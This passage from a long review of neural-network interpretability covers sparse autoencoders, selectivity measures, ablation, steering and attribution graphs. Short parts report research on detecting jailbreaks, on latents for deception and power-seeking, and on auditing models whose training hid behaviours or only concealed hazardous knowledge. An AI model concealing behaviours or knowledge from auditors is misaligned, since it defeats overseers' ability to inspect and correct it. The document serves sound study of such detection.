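- The combined map from variables to activations loses no information, the task depends on every variable, and training reaches the best possible solution. Large models make errors and can ignore details that rarely help, so these conditions are at best approximately true.
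- Few variables are active at once, and their directions are spread out well enough that different sparse combinations give different vectors. Toy networks often violate this by placing two features in opposite directions, where equal activations cancel out.
- The method can find the directions as well as the values. The usual guarantees of compressed sensing assume known directions, and Shi and colleagues stress that finding unknown ones is a separate problem. Results that solve it need further assumptions about the data.

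SAEs often fail to find the features even in synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other types of SAE 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

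In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a larger gap with the original ReLU design. Across 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered the full set. Only 0.42% of the features had a closely matching latent of their own, and the latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the features. In one setting, doubling the training time changed almost nothing.

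In some of these data sets, certain features appeared only alongside others, as "labrador" appears only with "dog". The theory of optimal dictionaries predicts that such pairs will merge, at least in the simplest case, but none did. Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs may not reach the optimum the theory describes. This would also help explain why random starts matter, since training can settle into many different solutions that are hard to improve by small steps. The possible gap is a reason for caution about both theories, because one describes what a perfect method could recover and the other describes what a perfect optimizer would choose.

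### Comparing networks through their dictionaries

If separately trained networks represent the same features, comparing their dictionaries might reveal agreement that comparing their neurons would miss. A neuron that mixes three uncorrelated features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 (1/√3) with a neuron in another network that responds to just one of them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) proves that two networks that mix features differently match perfectly once those features are recovered. The proof assumes that both networks mix exactly the same sparse features, that their directions keep sparse combinations distinct, and that the recovery method is exact.

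They then trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features from different random starts. The paired networks arranged their shared features differently, so few neurons had a close match. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons raised the match sharply for networks of 16 neurons and brought it close to perfect for networks of 32. The match got worse for networks of 8 neurons, probably because the two networks had kept different features. This fits the proof, which requires both networks to have the same features.

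The match also improved for full-sized image networks with the same architecture and different random starts. Longon and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's activity from another's, and latents helped only when they were used to predict the other network's neurons. They report a similar gain in predicting recordings from human brains.

The agreement is evidence that networks share structure that is hard to see in single neurons, as Bricken and colleagues had found with two small language models. It is weaker evidence that there is one correct dictionary, because nobody can check whether real networks have identical features, and SAEs of the same type and size tend to split and merge features in the same ways. SAEs of one size could find nearly the same dictionary in two networks, while SAEs of another size could find a different dictionary that matches just as well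 across both.

The evidence suggests that training partly determines which features a dictionary contains. Many common features appear whatever the random initialization, but their level of detail depends on the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, which the researcher chooses. An SAE therefore does not give localists a fixed inventory of units, and it only partly fulfils Plaut and McClelland's hope that training would replace the modeller's choices.

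### Using a dictionary that is not unique

A dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. Someone studying spelling might want one latent for words starting with "L", while someone studying capital letters would prefer the separate latents for "L" and "l" found in one Gemma dictionary.

When a conclusion depends on a particular latent, researchers can check whether it reappears when they retrain the SAE from other random initializations. They can also build a dictionary from latents that do reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most reproducible and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its latents depend less on any one initialization, but the method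 requires several training runs and doesn't guarantee that the latents are the network's own features.

Dictionaries are better for discovering concepts than for detecting ones that researchers can already name. No latent in Chanin and colleagues' tests detected first letters as well as a probe trained with labels. Shi and colleagues describe a wider comparison in which ordinary probes also did better on average, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. But researchers have to choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, and a dictionary can help them find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

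Paulo and Belrose mention a more ambitious hope, that researchers could list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. The same gaps rule this out, because a list that omits different features each time cannot support a claim that a feature is absent.

Finally, the theory of optimal dictionaries offers a quick check on whether a dictionary suits new data, which is to look for pairs of latents in which one is active only alongside the other. Dorrell applied the GPT-2 dictionary, trained on English web text, to other material and found no such pairs in English Wikipedia, but did find them in French and German Wikipedia and in computer code. One of the latents involved responds to islands and beaches in web text but to nested indentation in code, so its original label would badly mislead anyone who relied on it there.

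## How selectivity is measured, and how the measures mislead

A label such as "islands and beaches" depends on which inputs researchers choose and how they compare activations. Connectionists and neuroscientists faced the same choices when they recorded from single units. They developed several measures of selectivity, and a unit can look like an excellent detector by one measure and a poor one by another.

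### One unit and its scores

Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 shows a certain kind of butterfly, and that a binary unit fires on 90% of these images and on 1% of all others. Out of 100,000 images, the unit fires on 90 of the 100 that show the butterfly and on 999 of the 99,900 that don't.

| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| non-overlap (the strict localist test) | every member of the class must activate the unit more than any other input does | fail |
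| class selectivity index | average activation inside the class minus the average outside it, divided by their sum | 0.98 |
| recall, or sensitivity | share of the class that activates the unit | 90% |
| specificity | share of other inputs that leave the unit off | 99% |
| precision | share of the unit's firings that are on the class | 8% |

The index is (0.9 − 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.98, while the precision is only 90 / (90 + 999). The index compares an average butterfly with an average other image, so it takes no account of how many other images there are. Precision does:

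precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the share of other inputs that activate the unit, and p is the frequency of the class. For half of this unit's firings to be on butterflies, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. If f stays at 1% but half of the test images show butterflies, the precision rises to 99%, although the unit is the same.

The term "specificity" also has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues, like many interpretability researchers, use it for something close to precision, so this unit's specificity could be 99% or 8%, depending on the definition.

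Two other methods use examples instead of counts over all inputs. Many researchers inspect only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. If the butterfly unit had graded activations and responded slightly more to butterflies than to anything else, its 60 strongest images could all be butterflies, even though 92% of its firings are on other things. For an automated description score, a language model reads some activating inputs and writes a short description of what they share. A second model then uses the description to predict which further inputs activate the unit, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are. The score depends heavily on which further inputs the researchers choose.

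### Recordings from small networks

Bowers credits István Berkeley and colleagues with the first recordings in psychology from single hidden units of PDP networks, published in 1995. Their network judged 576 short logical arguments using ten hidden units with a Gaussian activation function. Such a unit is most active when its summed input is near a particular value, and less active when the sum is higher or lower. The team showed the trained network every argument and plotted each unit's activations as dots along a line. For many units, the dots fell into separate bands.

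Berkeley's *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes one unit with three bands of 192 arguments each. Its average activation was 0.82 for arguments containing "not both … and", 0.11 for "if … then" and 0.03 for "or". The weak activations in the two lower bands distinguish "if … then" from "or", so labelling the unit a "not both … and" detector leaves out part of what it represents. Yet its strongest examples would suggest that label, and the unit passes the non-overlap test for that connective, with a selectivity index of 0.84.

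This unit was unusually tidy. Another had a band near zero that contained 456 of the 576 arguments, which had no input property in common. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, objected that bands in such networks rarely stand for single things. Their own network used six hidden units to answer 312 questions about relatives in six family trees. For the question "Who is Victoria's father?", one unit's activation fell in a band for questions about either parent of a woman in Victoria's position, and another's fell in a band for questions about male relatives. Together the two bands identify the father, and two other units identify the family. The bands are easy to interpret, but the network still represents individual people by coarse coding.

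### What a selective response can establish

In 2009 Bowers argued that highly selective biological neurons support localist theories. In 2017 he added evidence from artificial networks, including Berkeley's units and the letter units in his own recall networks. He also cited a unit in a text-generating network that turned on at an opening quotation mark and stayed on until the closing one. Bowers calls a unit localist if it responds most strongly to one familiar, meaningful category, a definition close to Page's test.

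This definition is much easier to satisfy than the non-overlap test. Almost any unit has some category with the highest average activation, so the definition excludes few units unless it also requires a clear lead over the other categories. Bowers does mention a threshold above which an active word unit means that the model has identified its word. A unit that meets this condition has perfect precision above the threshold but might still miss most examples of the word.

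Plaut and McClelland replied in 2010 that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on all possible things. They discussed a study in which researchers showed 27 faces to monkeys and recorded from 850 neurons in the temporal lobe. One neuron responded strongly to one face and weakly to another, but it might have been responding to a part of the face that was distinctive in this set and common among other faces. A localist could say that the remaining neurons stood for faces outside the set, but then the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

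A neuron that responds strongly to one face and to none of 26 others chosen at random could still respond to as many as 11% of all faces, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli estimated to activate a neuron in the medial temporal lobe might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland pointed out that the estimate came from the share of distinct stimuli that activate a neuron, which was at least 0.2%. If each neuron responded to only one thing, there would be at most 500 things to respond to, which is far too few.

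In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers quotes his 2010 answer to the problem of things that people see only once, such as a particular piece of toast or a particular tulip. He agrees that the brain does not have enough neurons for every possible face, but suggests that one unit could represent tulips in general, while the vivid impression of a particular tulip comes from the other neurons active at the same time. This makes the theory easier to test, because the relevant class is now tulips, but researchers still have to decide which classes to test.

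In a small artificial network, researchers can at least test every input. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks to sort 500 artificial patterns into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as local only if its activations for one class did not overlap with those for the rest. If activations were random, the chance that all 50 members of a class would rank above the other 450 patterns is about 4 in 10⁷¹, so chance does not explain such units. Usually 0 to 10% of the hidden units met this criterion.

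The number of local units depended on the training. Very few appeared when each class had its own output unit, and more appeared with heavy dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units during training. With 90% dropout, the average rose from 18 to 74. The team's explanation is that if a fifth of the units are off, a fully distributed code always loses some information, while a class with its own unit is unaffected four times out of five. Copies of that unit can protect the class further, much as Feldman had argued about dying neurons.

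### Butterfly detectors in AlexNet

Image-recognition networks usually have one output unit per class, so these results suggest that the layer just before the output should contain few local units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested this layer and the two before it in AlexNet. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units on the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly.

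No unit passed the non-overlap test, but in the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class selectivity index above 0.9. Some units also met earlier researchers' standard for an object detector, which was that more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same kind of object. One of these units, in the first of the two fully connected hidden layers, seemed to detect monarch butterflies.

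| Measure | Result for the "monarch" unit |
|---|---|
| monarchs among its 60 strongest images | 59 |
| class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| share of all 1,241 monarch images among the strongest 60 | 5% |
| monarch images that did not activate it at all | 72 |

A lower threshold includes more butterfly images but also many other images. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is recall plus specificity minus 1. For each unit, they chose the class and threshold that gave the highest informedness. For every unit, at least 96% of the images that activated it at that threshold came from outside its class.

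Part of this apparently poor result follows from the measure. Informedness gives the same weight to recall and specificity however rare the class is, and monarchs made up only about 1 in 580 of the images. The butterfly unit from the start of this section has an informedness of 0.89 but a precision of 8%, so 92% of its firings would be false alarms. A higher threshold would raise precision and lower recall. More tellingly, no unit caught more than 8% of its own class when the threshold was high enough to exclude every other class.

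Gale and colleagues accept that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest a possible standard between the extremes, in which a unit must produce more hits than either misses or false alarms at some threshold. The butterfly unit with 90% recall would fail, because it has about eleven false alarms for every hit.

The comparison also depends on the classes. A unit might respond reliably to orange and black wings and still score poorly for monarchs because other insects have such wings. Gale and colleagues think that some of AlexNet's units respond to unidentified features that are more common in one class than in others. Their result is therefore strong evidence against hidden units for whole objects of the kinds AlexNet learned to name, but weaker evidence against other kinds of selective units.

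They also tested the units that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in more recent networks. None reached the 75% standard for buses, and at least one had no buses among the 60 images that activated it most strongly. Network Dissection counts an overlap of just over 4% as a match, so a unit can match a concept without detecting it reliably.

Pictures designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible, which Bowers had used as evidence for local codes, were no more reliable. Gale and colleagues generated such pictures for 3,299 units and asked people whether each unit's pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of viewers saw a common object for 59% of output units but for less than 5% of hidden units. Every viewer saw dogs in one hidden unit's pictures, and the photograph that activated the unit most was of a retriever, but its selectivity index was highest for the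 class "monitor".

Measures of selectivity disagree for faces as well as objects. Lado (2025) compared a broad range of measures of face selectivity in deep networks and found that they agreed poorly with rankings based on removing units.

### Searching language models for single neurons

Researchers can show AlexNet its whole training set, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore started from features they could label and searched for neurons that detect them. They used sparse probes, which are linear readouts limited to a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron finds the neuron that best detects the feature. The team tested over 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

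They used precision and recall to work out how a neuron differs from its label. One neuron fired on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles, which gave it high recall and low precision, so the label "passive verb" was too narrow. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones, so "verb" was too broad. Low precision can also mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated features, and only further inspection can distinguish this from a label that is too narrow.

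In the search for compound words, the probes found many neurons that almost perfectly separated a compound from other phrases containing only one of its words. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but on a wider range of text it also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Its strongest examples would not have revealed this variety, because in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

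Such neurons can still be useful in combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases. Because those other phrases differed between neurons, adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the team tested. Piercey and Dawson's network identified Victoria's father in much the same way.

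The base-rate problem also appeared in practice. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95. But the test set included only a sample of the other tokens, so titles were much more common in it than in ordinary text. When the team counted all of the neuron's activations, paper titles accounted for less than half. The rest were section titles, so the neuron was quite selective, but for a broader feature than its label described.

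A neuron's measured selectivity depends on which other inputs are in the test set, as well as how many. Suppose researchers are looking for a neuron for politicians. If they compare politicians' names with the names of other people, a neuron for politics in general will score well. If they compare them with random tokens, a neuron for people's names will score well, because few random tokens refer to people. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing other inputs that separate the feature from what usually accompanies it.

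The clearest single neurons responded to a kind of text, such as French or the programming language Go. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but say this is extremely hard to prove. A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare feature to show that a neuron also responds to it. A feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear only about three times in a sample of 300 million. Plaut and McClelland's objection therefore applies here too, even though researchers can record every unit.

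### The same problems with latents

Latents can be much more selective than neurons. Bricken and colleagues' main Arabic latent has a precision of 81%, although Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the text. It therefore fires on at most about 3 in 10,000 other tokens, a statistical specificity of at least 99.97%. If its false-positive rate were 1%, like the butterfly unit's, its precision could not exceed 12%.

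Judging a latent by its top examples is still misleading. The Arabic latent, for example, is far less precise when it is weakly active, so its top examples make it look more precise than it is.

Researchers cannot find the instances a latent misses by reading examples that activate it. The latent for words starting with "S" that stays off for "short" would pass any check that uses only inputs that activate it. To measure recall, researchers have to start with inputs that contain the feature and see which ones fail to activate the latent. This is easy for first letters and Arabic script, which a simple program can label, but much harder for a latent that seems to represent deception or sarcasm, because people disagree about which texts contain them.

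Automated descriptions can be too broad or too narrow, and a careless test will miss both errors. Suppose a latent that fires on "the" only in physics texts is described as "the word *the*", and the description is tested on 50 tokens that activate the latent and 50 random ones. The description correctly predicts all 50 activations. If one token in twenty is "the", it wrongly predicts activation for only two or three of the random tokens, so it scores about 97%. But if only 1% of all occurrences of "the" are in physics texts, the latent stays off for 99% of the tokens that fit the description. The description is far too broad, but the test barely detects this because so few of the random tokens are "the".

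A description is too narrow if the latent also fires on inputs the description doesn't cover, as the islands-and-beaches latent did on indented code. Such a description can still score perfectly if the describing model and the test both use only the strongest examples from one kind of text.

High scores in recent work can also mislead when a neuron rarely activates. Tigges and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for distinguishing activating passages from random text, which is a good result for such a test. But suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 95% and 1 passage in 1,000 activates the neuron. If someone used the description to search ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages they selected would activate the neuron.

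A fairer test would sample weak activations as well as strong ones, add inputs that fit the description but may not activate the latent, and correct for how common the feature is. Even a good score would show only that the description fits the latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, descriptions predicted activations almost as well for latents held near random directions as for fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues add that the network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

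### Asking people to compare neurons and directions

Descriptions by language models don't address the more basic question of whether people find learned directions easier to understand than neurons. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) studied this with three experiments. They recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks.

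They began with 80 neurons from ResNet50, an image-recognition network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most. They then split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions using CRAFT, which factorises a matrix of activations into non-negative parts and does not use a sparse autoencoder. From these ten, they chose the direction that was most often the strongest.

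Each participant completed trials for either neurons or directions. In each trial, nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction appeared on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it least appeared on the other. The participant had to decide which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Directions | Neurons |
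|---|---|---|
| ordinary photographs | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| weakly activating images matched by category where possible | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| photographs combined with synthetic images | 80.0% | 74.1% |

In the second experiment, the team tried to prevent a shortcut. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, a participant can reject a monkey without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common. The team therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same or similar categories as the strongly activating ones, but they say this only partly worked.

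The advantage for directions appeared in all three experiments and was larger in deeper layers. Raw accuracy understates this advantage somewhat, because people who don't know the answer guess right half the time. If we correct for guessing, participants in the second experiment knew the answer in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with neurons.

The task has the same weakness as other tests based on top examples. The strongly activating images all came from the top 150, so a neuron or direction could do well even if it responded more weakly to unrelated things. A "monarch" unit like AlexNet's would probably do well, since nearly all its strongest images show the same butterfly. The experiments also didn't test random directions, which can produce recognisable themes too.

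Colin and colleagues call their measure a loose proxy for interpretability and prefer to say that it measures how visually coherent a set of images is. People can group images correctly by colour or texture without being able to explain what the images have in common.

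## Whether a readable unit explains what the network does

Tests of selectivity compare a unit's activations with the inputs that cause them, so even a perfect score doesn't show how later layers use the unit. This was easy to overlook in many of the localists' models, because the modeller who labelled a unit had also set its connections.

### Transparency and an early warning

Page's manifesto listed several computational advantages of local codes. *Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on the manifesto, argues that clarity matters more than any of them. It says that distributed networks normally cannot be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology, while the processing in a localist network can be transparent. In another commentary, *Localist representations are a desirable emergent property of neurologically plausible neural networks*, Martindale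 also complained that distributed models are difficult to understand.

Localist units are easy to label partly because the modeller decides in advance what each one represents, such as a word in a model of reading.

In 1986, Hinton and colleagues granted that people find it easier to think they understand a network when they have put in all the connections themselves. But they warned that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences among its units.

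Their chapter mentions a 1981 model by McClelland in which this could happen. The model has a unit for each individual it represents, and the properties of a concept come from the interactions of many such units. Suppose a network of this kind represents 40 librarians, of whom 24 own cats. Activating "librarian" activates all 40 units, which give more support to "owns a cat" than to "has no cat". The result is a generalization that librarians own cats. Every unit has a correct label, but no unit or connection stands for that generalization, and deleting any one librarian's unit hardly changes it.

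Someone who claims to understand a unit may mean that its label is accurate, that the network uses the unit as the label suggests, or that a set of such units accounts for the network's behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence. A unit that detects French perfectly has no effect if all its outgoing weights are zero. In the librarian network, every active unit affects the answer, but explaining the answer requires the connections as well as the units' labels.

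Templeton and colleagues checked whether the labelled concept was reliably present when a latent was active, and then whether changing the latent's activation changed the output in a relevant way. They did this for the latents they examined most closely, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous method for testing whether their latents captured the model's computations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, while claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour.

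### Removing selective units

The simplest way to test whether a network uses a unit is to remove it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos, Matthew Botvinick (who had built the list-recall network with Plaut) and two co-authors did this with image classifiers. They held a unit at a fixed value and measured how much accuracy the network lost. In the convolutional networks, they did the same with feature maps, groups of units that detect one pattern at different places in the image.

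Removing selective units did about as much damage as removing unselective ones in a small network for handwritten digits, a network for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set, and a much larger one for the thousand classes of ImageNet. This suggests that the networks did not rely mainly on their selective units. In the CIFAR-10 networks, more selective feature maps tended to be less important. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other.

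Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Early layers tend to detect edges and colours that many classes share, so it is not very surprising if an early feature map that favours one class contributes little. The lack of any relationship in later layers is harder for a localist to explain.

Bolei Zhou, David Bau and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed. But removing a single unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted that loss well.

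Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one class when there are many classes. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 50 percentage points and leaves the other classes unchanged. With a thousand equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class would look twice as important. This reply is strong for ImageNet but weaker for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the same loss on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points.

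Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If an output needs only one of two identical units, removing either one alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the output. Matthew Leavitt and Morcos noted in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that when Zhou and colleagues removed many units together, selectivity did seem to help the network. Jumpei Ukita found that removing units selective for edge orientation harmed accuracy more than removing less selective ones. Whether selectivity predicts importance therefore depends partly on what the units are selective for.

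### Training networks without selective units

Removing a unit shows whether a finished network relies on it, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training objective to

classification error − α × average class selectivity

A positive α rewards the network for making its units more selective, and a negative α penalises it for doing so.

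Networks could do well with much less selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 without affecting test accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In a network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks work.

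This is better evidence than removing units, because redundant units cannot explain it. But the penalty applies to individual units. A network that sorts images into ten classes still reads each class along some direction in its last layer, so directions that favour particular classes must exist there even if no single unit favours one. The experiment is therefore evidence against local codes for classes in individual units, but weaker evidence about codes along other directions.

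*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in networks trained on ImageNet, class-selective neurons appear in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then become much less common. Removing them during this early phase did real damage. Penalising selectivity early also harmed the final network, while penalising it later made little difference. The selective neurons in a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage when the network depended on them. The same paper cites a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selective ones were more robust to naturalistic changes to the images.

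All of these studies measured selectivity for the classes that the networks were trained to recognize, so a unit for something that several classes share, such as wheels, would score low even if the network depended on it. The results therefore show that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, but they do not show that readable units are unimportant.

### Steering with latents

Language model researchers often turn a latent up instead of removing it, which they call steering. They run an SAE on an activation vector, set one latent to a new value and rebuild the vector. They also add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so only the chosen latent's contribution changes. When Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

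This would be hard to explain if the direction had nothing to do with the bridge. But the intervention was far outside the normal range, and it also affected other features. Suppose a latent's highest normal activation is 8 and we set it to 80. A feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the latent's direction also receives 8, which might be as much as it ever gets in ordinary text. Some of the change in behaviour could come from such overlaps. Strong steering shows that a direction can change the output, but the network may not rely on that direction under ordinary conditions.

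A label can also mislead readers about how the network uses a latent. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking, but cautioned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A latent for deception might be active because the input is a novel about a fraud.

Steering is also meant to be useful, so Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues built a benchmark, AxBench (2025), to compare it with simpler ways of changing a model's behaviour. They took concepts from descriptions of latents in public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic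 mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so an answer that only repeated "bridge" would score 0.

In AxBench, asking for a concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while steering with latents scored 0.165. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.239. AxBench also tested how well each method detected a concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference of averages scored 0.942 and the latents 0.695.

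The prompting result matters for controlling a model, but it is less relevant to whether the model uses its latents, because a prompt can change behaviour without our learning anything about the activations. The difference of averages is a fairer comparison because, like a latent, it gives a direction in activation space. Its large lead in detection suggests that many latents do not match their descriptions well. Some of the mismatch may come from the descriptions, which AxBench treated as the concepts that the latents should represent.

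In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored latents separately on how well they captured patterns in the input and on how strongly they affected the output in a way people could recognise. Few latents scored high on both. Leaving out latents with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as good, competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. The low scores in AxBench therefore came partly from choosing latents by what activates them. A later reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes the benchmark's ranking more directly.

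This finding also shows that a latent's label can be accurate without explaining how the model uses the latent. One latent that fires on questions about bridges may help the model recognise the topic, while a different one makes it write about bridges. Labelling both "bridge" would hide this difference.

Individual neurons can be used for steering too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open language models by both what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and steering with these vectors worked about as well as trained methods, without any further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

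Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden. They used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A neuron can evidently be worth studying even when a trained classifier is the better detector.

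### Latents as probes for harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether latents help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A good detector has to work on kinds of requests missing from its training data, such as new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The team hoped latents would help with this, because a detector built from a few general concepts might pick up fewer accidental patterns in the training data.

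Ordinary linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of requests. A probe limited to one SAE latent could not fit even the training data well. Probes using about twenty latents were good enough on familiar requests, but clearly worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the vectors that the SAE rebuilt. These probes could use every direction, not just a few latents, but they still did worse on new kinds of requests than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some relevant information that a better choice of latents could not have recovered, which helps to explain the failure.

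These results are strong evidence against using that generation of SAEs as detectors, although detecting harmful intent with a probe does not show that the model acts on that information. The team still found latents helpful for spotting accidental patterns in poor data sets, but it made SAE research a lower priority.

### How an attribution graph explains an answer

Steering and probing usually concern one direction at a time. Explaining a whole answer requires a set of features and an account of how they affect each other. The best-known attempt is the attribution graph, which Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They built each graph in several steps:

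1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to rebuild the outputs of the language model's MLPs.
2. They substituted the transcoder for the MLPs. The result, called a replacement model, computes with latents where the original used neurons.
3. For a particular prompt, they fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each other token, at their values in the original model. They fixed the scaling factors of the normalisation in the same way.
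4. They added an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLPs' real output and the transcoder's version.
5. They calculated how much each active latent directly contributed to each later latent and to the output, then removed the least important nodes and connections.

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes the direct effect of one latent on another linear, so the effect equals an activation multiplied by a weight. The resulting graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible next tokens.

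A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by Lindsey and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas latents with that of the California latents, the model answered Sacramento.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is much like the conjunctive units that Hinton and colleagues had proposed. Here the latents' labels and connections explain a good deal about how the model reached its answer.

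### What the error terms hide

The local replacement model includes error terms, so by construction it reproduces the original model's output exactly on the prompt under study, however poor the transcoder is. For example, if the MLPs in one layer contribute 10 to the model's preference for "Austin" and the latents supply only 6, the error term supplies the remaining 4.

The graph cannot explain those 4 points, because an error term has no incoming connections. They might come from a second route through "Texas", or from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The error term is also correct only for the prompt on which the researchers calculated it. If we change Dallas to Oakland but keep the old error term, it still adds 4 to "Austin", although the original model might now add nothing.

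Without error terms, the replacement model is much less accurate. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the best transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. Small errors at each layer can cause this. If replacing one layer left the top token unchanged on 96% of prompts, and errors in different layers were independent, replacing all 18 would leave it unchanged on only 48%. Real errors are not independent, but each layer's input does include the errors of earlier layers.

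Bushnaq estimated the damage from SAEs in lost training compute, but only for one SAE at one layer. Studying circuits of latents requires inserting SAEs in several layers at once, which he warned could degrade the model further. He added that many researchers outside the field did not realise how large the damage was, partly because papers reported it on a linear scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss is much harder to reduce when it is already low.

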